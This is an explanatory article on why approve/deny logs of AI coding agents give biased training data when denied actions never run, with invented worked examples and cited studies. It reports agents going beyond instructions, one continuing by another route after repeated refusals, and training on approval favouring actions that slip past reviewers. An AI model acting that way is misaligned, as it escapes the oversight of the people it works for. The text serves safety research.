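# Learning from human approve and deny logs when denied actions are never observed

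## What an approve/deny log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of these actions can do damage, so many agents first ask a person, the reviewer, to approve or deny each one. The software keeps an approval log of the proposed actions, the decision on each, and the outcomes of those that ran. Developers can use the log to train the agent, to train a reward model (a model that scores an agent's behaviour during training), or to build a gate, an automatic rule or model that allows or blocks actions in the reviewer's place. In all of these uses, developers don't know what the denied actions would have done, because those actions never ran. The only known outcomes are from actions that a reviewer already thought acceptable.

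### One denied request

Suppose a coding agent is trying to fix a failing test. It asks to delete and rebuild a table in the staging database, a copy of the product's database that several teams share for testing. The reviewer remembers that a colleague is showing the product to a customer from that copy this afternoon, and denies the request. A day earlier another reviewer approved a request of the same kind, and nothing broke. The log now has these two rows:

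| Day | Features x | Decision D | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | database command, shared staging copy | 1 (approved) | 0 (harmless) |
| Tuesday | database command, shared staging copy | 0 (denied) | empty |

The features x are whatever the log records about a request before the decision. D is 1 if the reviewer approved and 0 if the reviewer denied. Y is the outcome if the action runs, simplified here to harmful (1) or harmless (0). Y is also defined for Tuesday's request, because the deletion would either have spoiled the demonstration or not. Statisticians call Y a potential outcome, and the log shows it only where D = 1.

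Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a real log with roughly this shape. A log event records the tool's name, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and the source of the decision, which may be the user, a configuration setting or an automatic script. In the more detailed traces, each tool call can have one record for the wait on a permission decision and another for the execution. Anthropic says these traces omit the text of the user's prompts and the details of the tool's inputs by default. An organisation that keeps the defaults therefore has less information in x than the reviewer had on the screen.

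*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which none of 300 denied operations took effect and the agents completed 293 of 300 approved ones. In one of the other seven, the agent confused a customer's profile address with the address on an order, and in another, the agent asked again about an action that had already been approved. An approved row can therefore also lack an outcome, though far less often than a denied one. The arithmetic below assumes that every approved action runs.

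### Loans, bail and the name

Lenders met the empty cell long before software companies did. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of those 4,000 borrowers 169 defaulted, or 4.2%. The other 5,780 applicants got no loan and so have no repayment record. Since the bank turned down the people it judged most likely to default, 4.2% is probably too low for the whole pool of applicants. (Credit scorers call the attempt to fill in the missing repayments reject inference.)

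An approval log has evidence on the actions a stricter rule would have blocked, but none on the extra actions a looser rule would have let through. Loan records have the same limitation. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate very small loans. The repayment data showed whether borrowers defaulted on loans that a human officer had granted and the model would have refused, but there was no repayment data for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have granted.

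Selective labels are data in which an earlier decision determined whether the outcome was seen. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which D'Amour credits with coining the term, uses bail as an example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only a defendant at home has a real chance to miss the court date. The statistical difficulty is older than the term, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) connects it to work in econometrics by Heckman (1979) and Manski (1989). Researchers have since found it in many other settings, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation (*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, 2024).

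Another problem with bail data is that they often record an outcome for defendants who were denied bail, although no one observed whether those defendants would have appeared if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, typically because they escaped or died. The others appeared because they were in jail. A model that takes those labels at face value will learn that the people judges worried about most are almost perfectly reliable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that defendants may also stay in jail after a judge sets bail because they cannot raise the money.

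Denied agent requests can easily be mislabeled as harmless. A dashboard that counts incidents per request will show zero for every denied request, and a careless export will record those zeros as harmless outcomes. The outcome cell for a denied request has to stay empty, or the log needs a separate column that marks which outcomes could be observed.

### What would make the approved actions a fair sample

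We could learn about the denied actions from the approved ones if the two groups were alike in the relevant respects. Statisticians have precise terms for this condition.

The approval probability, or propensity, is the chance that a request with recorded features x was approved, written P(D = 1 | x). Overlap is the condition that every kind of request under study had some chance of approval, so P(D = 1 | x) > 0 for each x. If reviewers deny every request of some kind, overlap fails for that kind and the log has no outcomes for it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating the experts' agreement in such cases as a sign that they were right, and filling in the labels accordingly. That may be reasonable, but those labels rest on an assumption about the experts rather than on observed outcomes.

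Ignorable selection is the assumption that, among requests with the same recorded features, approval is unrelated to outcome. In symbols, P(D = 1 | x, Y) = P(D = 1 | x). *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) states the same condition for loans under its usual statistical name, "missing at random". The name misleads newcomers, since nobody has to approve anything at random. A reviewer who denied all database commands after 6 p.m. and approved nine in ten before then would satisfy the condition, provided the log records the time and the choice among the earlier requests has nothing to do with their outcomes. (Overlap would still fail for the evening ones.)

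Monday's and Tuesday's requests violate the assumption. Their recorded features are identical, but the reviewer told them apart by the demonstration that afternoon, which is not in the log. This is hidden reviewer information, meaning anything missing from the log that influenced the reviewer and bears on the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) write it as U in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. In their model, approval is unrelated to outcome once both x and U are held fixed. An analyst who had both could therefore correct for the selection with standard methods, but the log contains only x.

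Hidden information can also violate overlap. A reviewer may approve staging-database commands fairly often overall but never approve those that would interrupt a demonstration. Chen and colleagues therefore require a positive chance of approval at nearly every combination of x and the hidden information U, which nobody can confirm from a log that omits U.

### Ten thousand invented requests

An invented example makes the sizes concrete. A company's coding agents send reviewers 10,000 requests, and the log records only the type of each one. Type A requests are routine software installs. Type B requests change resources that several teams share, like the staging database. Type C requests send data outside the company. The log shows the following:

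| Type | Requests | Approved | Harmful among approved | Harm rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine installs | 8,000 | 7,800 | 39 | 0.5% |
| B: changes to shared resources | 1,500 | 900 | 36 | 4.0% |
| C: sending data outside | 500 | 0 | – | – |
| All | 10,000 | 8,700 | 75 | 0.86% |

A harmless action gains the company 1 unit, a harmful one loses it 20, and a denied one counts as 0. If an action has probability p of being harmful, approving it is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p on average, so approving is better than denying when p is below 1/21, about 4.8%. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, derives the same rule for known success probabilities on a different scale, accepting when the chance of success exceeds a threshold c, which here is 20/21. Counting denials as 0 is a simplification. Wei notes that the loss from a rejection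 can't be known when it depends on the outcome the rejection prevented, and denying an agent's harmless request does lose somebody some time.

From the log alone, the company would conclude that type A is safe and that type B is barely worth approving. At a 4.0% harm rate, a type B action is worth 1 − 21 × 0.04 = 0.16 units. A gate that approved all 1,500 type B requests would therefore appear to earn 240 units, a small improvement on the 144 units from the reviewers' 900 approvals.

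Because the example is invented, it can also include what no real log has, the outcomes that the denied requests would have had:

| Type | Denied | Would have been harmful | Harm rate among denied | True harm rate, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.54% |
| B | 600 | 180 | 30% | 14.4% |
| C | 500 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| All | 1,300 | 234 | 18% | 3.09% |

The reviewers of type B used information that the log doesn't record. The requests they denied were more than seven times as likely to be harmful as those they approved, yet only the decision distinguishes the two groups in the log. A gate that approved all 1,500 requests would let through 216 harmful actions and lose a net 3,036 units (1,284 gained on the harmless actions, 4,320 lost on the harmful ones). The reviewers were wrong to deny the 200 installs as a group, since only 2% were harmful and approving them all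 would have produced a net gain.

The example also simplifies by assuming that an action's outcome doesn't depend on who approves it or what happens to the other requests. This assumption is standard in this literature, and D'Amour describes it for loans and bail. It is less reliable for agents, because one approved deletion can change what the next command does, and an agent that is denied may try another way to reach the same goal.

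### The size of the bias

The error in the type B estimate follows from a short calculation. Write E[Y | x] for the true harm rate among all requests with features x. Because each request is either approved or denied, the true rate is a weighted average of the two groups:

E[Y | x] = P(D = 1 | x) × E[Y | x, D = 1] + (1 − P(D = 1 | x)) × E[Y | x, D = 0]

Subtracting the rate among approved requests, E[Y | x, D = 1], from both sides gives the amount by which the log understates the harm:

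E[Y | x] − E[Y | x, D = 1] = (1 − P(D = 1 | x)) × (E[Y | x, D = 0] − E[Y | x, D = 1])

The bias is the share of requests denied, multiplied by the difference in harm rate between denied and approved requests. For type B it is 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.04) = 0.104, the difference between the 4.0% harm rate among approved requests and the 14.4% rate among all requests. For type A it is 0.025 × (0.02 − 0.005), or about 0.04 percentage points. Type C has no approved requests, so E[Y | x, D = 1] is undefined and the formula does not apply.

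The first factor on the right-hand side, the share of requests denied, can be calculated from the log. When that share is small, the bias is small however the reviewers made their decisions. Even if all 200 denied installs had been harmful, the true rate for type A would be only about 2.5 percentage points above the logged one. The second factor can't be calculated from the log because it contains E[Y | x, D = 0], the average of the empty cells. Under ignorable selection, this average equals the rate among approved requests and the bias is zero. If reviewers deny the more dangerous requests, as intended, the bias is positive and the log makes the agent's proposals look safer than they are. For a given share of denials and a given true harm rate, the better reviewers are at spotting danger that the log does not record, the more the approved actions understate the harm rate of all proposed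 actions. If reviewers denied mostly harmless requests, the error would run in the opposite direction.

The same formula applies to the whole log, without any features. Reviewers denied 13% of requests, and the harm rates were 18% among the denied and 0.86% among the approved. The gap between the log's 0.86% and the true rate of 3.09% is therefore 0.13 × (0.18 − 0.0086), or 2.2 percentage points. The careless export that fills the empty cells with zeros gives a slightly worse estimate of 0.75%, or 75 harms in 10,000 requests. That figure is a correct count of the harm that occurred under these reviewers, but it underestimates how much harm the agents would cause without them.

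### Why more rows of the same log do not help

Collecting more data of this kind would make matters worse, because it would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate. With 900 approved type B actions and 36 harms, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from about 2.7% to 5.3%. That range includes the break-even point of 4.8%, so a cautious analyst would hold off. If the log grew a hundredfold, to 90,000 approved type B actions, while the agents and reviewers behaved as before, the interval would shrink to between 3.9% and 4.1%. Approving everything would then seem clearly justified, even though the true rate would still be 14.4%.

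The interval reflects only sampling variation among approved actions, and it narrows around their harm rate as the log grows. Chen and colleagues make the same point about classifiers. As the sample grows, the error rate computed on labelled cases converges to the error rate among approved cases, which generally differs from the rate in the whole population.

Two different worlds could produce the same log. Suppose that in the first, 24 of the 600 denied type B requests would have been harmful, which is 4%, the same rate as among the approved ones. In the second, 180 would have been harmful. The worlds differ only in the outcomes of denied requests, which the log leaves blank. Approving all type B requests would earn 240 units in the first world and lose 3,036 in the second. No method of analysis can determine from the log alone which world produced it, even if the log were a hundred times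 larger and built the same way.

In *Learning What to Skip*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this form for a different decision. They study teams of language-model agents in which one plans, others carry out the plan, another verifies the answer and another summarises it, and ask when a step such as verification can be skipped to save money. Logs of complete runs show only how well the team did with the verifier. Their proof constructs two cases that produce exactly the same logs, one in which skipping the verifier never matters and one in which it sometimes ruins the answer. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) gets around the same limitation in logs of agents that use tools by returning to the decision in a simulated environment and forcing each permitted alternative in turn.

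Xu and colleagues allow two ways to infer the unseen results: a record of what happened when someone did intervene, or an assumption that links the unseen results to the seen ones. In an approval log, the first means finding out what some denied actions would have done, and the second means assuming something like ignorable selection. Another 500 denials from the same reviewers would only add 500 rows with no outcome. New rows can help if they come from a different process, such as a reviewer who approves some of the type C requests that everyone else denied.

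## Whether to predict the reviewer's decision or the action's outcome

A developer who trains a model on an approval log has to choose what the model will predict. The easiest choice is the reviewer's decision, which the log records for every request. The developer may care more about whether the action would do harm, or whether the user wants it done. The choice matters for the minority of requests where these three differ. In most cases they agree, as when a user wants a routine install, the reviewer approves it and nothing breaks.

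### Three targets and their labels

The decision D and the outcome Y are as defined above. Write W = 1 if the user wants the action and W = 0 if not. In the invented log of 10,000 requests, the three have very different numbers of labels:

| Target | Question | Requests with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Decision D | Would the reviewer approve this? | 10,000 |
| Outcome Y | Would this do harm if it ran? | 8,700 |
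| User's wish W | Does the user want this done? | 0 |

The last count is zero because an approval is only indirect evidence of what the user wants. On Tuesday, the user who started the agent presumably wanted the staging table rebuilt, but the reviewer denied it for a colleague's sake. Conversely, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a developer whose agent, once it had full permission, sometimes created extra files and changed the project's README. Those changes were permitted and probably harmless, but the developer had not asked for them.

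Even W has more than one part. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) separates what a task authorises from what a person prefers. Paying for an airport ride that the user requested is part of the task, but the user may still want the agent to ask before it pays.

### The case for predicting decisions

Every row has a decision D, including the 500 type C requests that reviewers always denied, so a developer can estimate P(D = 1 | x) for all requests without assuming anything about unobserved outcomes.

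The user's authority is another reason to predict the reviewer's decision. The files, money and contacts belong to the user, and for many requests the right answer depends only on what the user prefers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people which personal data an assistant could share with online tools. On average, participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance. They disagreed most about items such as account credentials and driver's licence numbers, and a developer would seem to have little basis for overruling either side.

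The same researchers built a model that combines a user's earlier answers with those of people who answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of held-out decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those in the quarter of requests where it was most confident. Predicting "share" every time would have scored 69%, since 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were permissions to share. Without any of the user's earlier answers, the model scored 66.9%, and answers to one to four earlier queries added 10.8 points. These scores cover only questions that users were willing to settle permanently, because the researchers kept "always share" and "never share" answers and dropped those that told the assistant to ask again next time. The dropped answers made up more than half of all answers on average.

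Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, obtained lower figures for smartphone permissions. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people on whether an app should get access to things like the camera or contacts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, matched 66.49% of the decisions without information about the user, and 70.42% when given a short statement of the user's privacy preferences. Denying every request would have matched about 56%. Agreement with individual users ranged from 22% to 100%, and the statement lowered agreement for some users.

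The researchers then showed participants some of the personalised model's choices, with its reasons. In 611 cases where the model and the user had disagreed on whether to allow or deny, users agreed with the model 49% of the time and disagreed with it 42% of the time. They were much more likely to change their minds when they had allowed something the model denied (60%) than in the reverse case (27%). The model's explanations may have persuaded some of them. Still, a model that matched every recorded decision would have reproduced the choices these users later reversed.

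*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to ask for approval by predicting the developer's decisions. After each approval or denial, the agent updates a simple statistical model with 13 inputs, including the size of the proposed change, its security sensitivity and the counts of earlier approvals and denials. After five approvals of changes to a utility file, the agent asks about that file less often. The test used simulated developers, and the system inferred that any who approved at least 90% of requests wanted fewer check-ins.

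A gate can also agree with reviewers more often and still produce worse outcomes. In the invented log, a gate that approves all requests of types A and B and denies type C matches the reviewers on 9,200 of the 10,000 decisions, or 92%. A stricter gate that also denies type B matches them on only 89%. Yet the first gate yields 4,061 units and the stricter one 7,097, because the first approves the 180 harmful type B requests that reviewers had stopped. A model that predicts the more likely decision from x would produce the first gate, because reviewers approved 60% of type B requests and the model lacks the other information they used to choose which ones to approve.

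### How often reviewers approve dangerous commands

The invented reviewers of type B were good at their job, but real ones may not be, and a model of real reviewers' decisions will copy their mistakes. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic had an interest in a good result because it makes the classifier and was announcing it as the new default.

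Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This doesn't prove they are careless with the prompts, since most of the commands are probably safe and a plan gives people more to disagree with. But agreement with users is nearly worthless as a measure of a gate, because a gate that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time.

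Many users have stopped deciding case by case. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much because a script can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at some point, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Logs from these users will contain many approvals that nobody considered.

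To find out how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment made for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew it was an evaluation but didn't know which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's response. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

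The testers denied 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had denied. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Adding these testers' denials to the classifier's blocks would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to only 943.

Testers denied about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomised when in the session the command appeared, so part of the drop may come from hasty testers getting through more prompts. Either way, a model trained on these decisions and the number of earlier prompts would learn to let more dangerous commands through late in a session.

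The 13.6% figure probably depends on the test conditions. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and each saw one planted command among many ordinary ones. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game with 409,000 decisions. Players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Under time pressure, the average player missed one in three threats. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear a folder of build output. People seem to deny far more when they expect danger, and a model of their decisions will learn that expectation along with their judgement.

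Anthropic's experiment also leaves out how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 ordinary ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. The classifier checks an action against rules on harms such as irreversible deletion, then checks whether the user authorised it. "Clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting the copies on a shared server. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier approval or a vague instruction as consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a stress test of an early version by researchers outside Anthropic.

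Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people who constantly have to approve actions will not keep an agent safe. Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

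Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. The scoring is still a good example for developers because it keeps Y and W separate.

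### What an approval or a denial means

A survey and interviews by Salerno and colleagues help explain the high approval rates. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey's permission questions, 33.6% had become less careful about requests over time and 20.6% approved by default. Some of the 18 people interviewed described clicking through familiar prompts or approving in a rush to deliver. The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and shouldn't by itself count as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically. This is a problem for Shukla and colleagues' 90% threshold, which the overall approval rate in Claude Code exceeds.

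Other reviewers approve actions without the facts they need to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review was part of the cause in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the files (some reports involved both). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

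Asking people for their preferences in advance can yield few labels. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, 7 of them outside the assigned task. One group could first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postpones the decision. Of the 148 out-of-task actions that later ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted. The group approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in a group that had to decide on every action. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who chose "never" for some kind of action got no prompts about it, but it suggests that the interface can change D for the same request.

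Denials are also hard to interpret. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Interventions include more than denials, but labelling every denied action as harmful would probably mislabel many that were merely unwanted. The survey also found that even among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

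A denial can also apply to one action or to a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues contrast forbidding an agent to read a password file with forbidding anything that requires the password. One of their interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. Tuesday's denial was narrower and meant only "not this afternoon". All of these denials look the same in a log that records only D = 0. A short menu of reasons on the deny button (dangerous, wrong approach, more than I asked for, not now) would distinguish most of them with little extra effort.

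### Harm from several approved steps

Outcome labels have their own difficulty, because an action's outcome can depend on earlier steps that the request doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer who sees only this last request has no reason to deny it. But approving it sends the auditor the raw rows, which the user wanted to withhold.

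If a reviewer approved both steps, it's unclear which approval should get Y = 1. The leak happens only if both the copying and the sending run, so stopping either would have prevented all of the harm. If each approval is labeled with the harm that stopping its step would have prevented, one leak counts twice, and splitting the harm evenly between them would be arbitrary. Labeling only the sending could teach a gate that reports to auditors are dangerous, while labeling only the copying could teach it that putting invoices in a file is dangerous.

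A developer can do better by adding the file's history to x. The gate then predicts what sending the file would do, given everything that has already run. This has a definite answer, because sending raw rows would leak data but sending totals wouldn't. Copying the data still has no outcome of its own until someone decides whether to send the file, so for steps like this the developer has to label the whole sequence.

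Reviewers need the history as well. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with a full log in time order, and 24.2% with a display that stated the combined effect of the steps. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either the full log or the combined-effect display.

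### Choosing the target

A useful test is whether the system would do its job if the model predicted its target perfectly. If it wouldn't, more data of the same kind can't help.

The user's decision, D, passes this test for a tool meant to save the user clicks. A perfect model of D would give the user's answer without interrupting them, and the log has a label for every request. The tool will also repeat the user's lapses, so it should act alone only when its prediction is confident and a wrong approval is easy to undo. It should learn only from decisions a person made, not from approvals issued by a standing rule.

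A gate meant to prevent harm shouldn't be trained to predict the reviewer's decision, because a perfect copy of Anthropic's testers would have approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. It has to predict the outcome, Y, so the developer will have to estimate the missing outcomes or pay to obtain them. Past denials can still help identify dangerous requests, as they would for the invented type B requests. But a gate that is supposed to replace the reviewer can't use the reviewer's decision on a new request as an input.

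An agent should be trained mainly to propose what the user wants (W), with harm (Y) as a separate constraint, because users sometimes ask for harmful things. Rewarding approval instead would favour whatever gets past reviewers, and repeated training could entrench the kinds of harm they regularly miss. The log doesn't label W directly, but the developer can later show users a sample of approved and denied actions and ask which ones they wanted, much as Groschupp and colleagues did with phone permissions. Those answers will be few, but they can show how reliably an approval indicates that the user wanted the action.

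## Checking the log before training on it

An approval log can mislead a model trained on it because some rows record decisions that no person made, some approved actions never ran, and an agent that keeps retrying can fill several rows with one denied action. A developer can find most of these problems by counting and matching records. The order of the five checks below matters, because approval rates are unreliable until the rows are correct.

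### 1. Find the actions that nobody reviewed

Reviewers see only the requests that the software sends them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products offered approval prompts as of April 2026, but the products also let many actions skip them. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode first settles any action that matches one of the user's standing rules. Of the remaining actions, most file reads and edits in the working directory go ahead without review, and nearly all others go to the classifier. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex runs actions without review if they stay inside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Users can send the remaining requests to an automatic reviewer or turn prompts off.

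The requests that reach a person are therefore a selected group that changes over time. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" click widens what the agent may do without asking, with no principled way to narrow it again. A user who exempts installs and test runs will then see mainly the harder requests, so their approval rate may fall even if their standards stay the same. Auto mode selects requests differently. It goes back to prompting after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, so some of the human decisions in its logs come from sessions that had already run into trouble.

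Unreviewed actions ran, so they have outcomes but no reviewer's decision. They should stay in the data with D left blank and be used only as evidence about harm.

Automatic denials also need to be separated from human ones, because some automatic denials are not judgements that the action was dangerous. Claude Code denies an action when its classifier returns no usable verdict. It also denies any action that needs approval when no user is present, unless a rule or script approves the action. Codex labels some automatic reviews "Timed out" or "Aborted" rather than "Denied".

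In Claude Code's exported log, the field to check is the source of the decision:

| Logged source | What happened | Did a person judge this request? |
|---|---|---|
| user_reject | The user chose "No" | Usually |
| user_abort | The user dismissed the prompt without answering | No |
| user_temporary | The user said yes, once or for the session | Usually |
| user_permanent | The user said yes and "don't ask again" | Usually |
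| hook | A script decided | No |
| config | A rule, permission mode, earlier session grant or classifier decided, or the prompt failed | No |

The table uses "usually" because the labels depend on the kind of session. In interactive command-line sessions, Anthropic logs a "don't ask again" click once as user_permanent and logs later matches as config. In non-interactive sessions, every later match is also logged as user_permanent, so one click can look like hundreds of deliberate approvals. Versions before 2.1.216 also logged some failed prompts as user_reject. The config label doesn't show which rule or setting applied, although separate records of permission mode changes can narrow it down. For Cowork, its desktop agent, Anthropic adds a field that distinguishes a classifier's "block" from "no_verdict" and "unavailable".

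### 2. Confirm that the decisions took effect

An action may run after a recorded denial or fail to run after a recorded approval. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, an audit from November 2026, tested for both problems. One of its tests used 100 public workflows for n8n, a tool that links applications into automated sequences. The researchers tried to run each workflow twice from the same point, once with Approve and once with Reject, and intercepted outgoing requests so that nothing real happened. They could compare the two runs fairly in 59 workflows, and four of those carried out the protected action after Reject. Three never checked the answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, which wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four contained an approval step, so checking only that one existed would have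 missed the fault.

In the audit's separate test of language models, seven of 300 approved actions stayed unfinished. In one of the seven, the agent had found a price difference and asked again, which was arguably the right thing to do. Of another 3,300 approved actions, 68 (2.1%) stayed unfinished.

The software that runs an agent can lose far more. In tests of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, half of 672 approved actions never ran after a pause, even though the framework had saved the approvals. Google's Agent Development Kit ran only one of two approved cancellations when both approvals arrived in one reply. With another framework, Agno, the researchers approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then broke that condition, but the transfer still went through in all four trials, so its outcome belongs to a situation the reviewer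 hadn't approved.

These counts are not estimates of how common such faults are, because the researchers chose risky cases and repeated many of them. Developers need to test their own system, preferably with the same paired method, and check the resulting files or account records rather than the agent's report.

An existing log can be checked by matching each decision to its result, which Claude Code records under the same identifier. An accepted request without a result is unfinished or lost, and a rejected request with a result is a fault. The result shows only that the tool finished and whether it succeeded. A script may have rewritten the command during the permission decision, so the command that ran can differ from the one in the decision record. Ordinary security logs provide a further check. OpenAI notes that, for Codex, these logs show which processes started, which files changed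 and which network connections the agent attempted.

The cleaned log needs a column for whether the action ran, separate from D. An approved action that never ran should have an empty outcome cell, not a zero. If seven in 300 of the invented log's 8,700 approvals had not run, the harm rate among actions that ran would be 0.88% instead of 0.86%, which hardly matters. If half had not run, as with CrewAI, it would be 1.7%. The outcome of a denied action that ran by mistake is worth keeping, but such cases come from a faulty workflow, so a handful of them can't represent denials in general.

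### 3. Link each denial to what followed

After a denial, an agent may repeat the request, edit it, try another route or drop the task. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured some of this with an automatic policy checker and simulated customers. When the checker gave no explanation, it blocked 983 calls for 620 distinct actions, 34 of which later ran once the agent had met the missing requirement, for example by getting the customer's confirmation. When the checker named the broken rule and gave a hint, it blocked 719 calls for 526 distinct actions, 48 of which later ran. The rates may differ with human reviewers, who explain themselves less consistently, but their logs can also record several denials for one action, including an action that later ran.

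Repeated requests distort approval rates. The invented log assumes no repeats, but if its 600 denied type B requests included them at a rate of 983 requests to 620 distinct actions, they would represent only about 380 distinct actions. Reviewers would then have approved about 70% of distinct type B actions, rather than 60%. Some calls were also stopped for reasons other than policy. Of the 1,702 stopped calls in the two versions of the experiment, 17 had arguments in the wrong format and 72 hit faults in the software connecting the checker to the task.

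Copying the outcome of a successful retry into the empty cell of the original denial is usually wrong, because something has changed in between. If the agent rebuilds the staging table on Wednesday and nothing breaks, this shows only that the rebuild was harmless after the demonstration.

Edited requests have the same problem. Sankar and colleagues searched afterwards for small edits that would have satisfied the policy, and found one for 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value. In 22 of those 88 cases, the agent had later made the same edit itself. Most of the 88 edits sent a refund to the customer's original payment method, and a harmless refund there is little evidence of what a refund to a different account would have done.

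A developer can group attempts that share a session, a target and a goal, then mark whether the same action later ran, an edited version ran, the agent reached the goal another way, or nothing followed. Someone should read a sample of the groups, because software will often misjudge whether two commands had the same goal.

Approvals need following up too, because many objections come later, and a log that stops at the approval leaves them out. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5% of turns but objected after it had finished in 45.7%, according to a language model that classified their messages. Only 59% of the code produced by all the agents in the data survived into the users' commits, the saved versions of a project.

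Abandoned sessions may be missing from the data. The captured sessions had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 65.9 if missing abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. Developers can do the same calculation for their own logs, using a range of plausible shares for the missing sessions.

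### 4. Ask when harm would appear and who would notice

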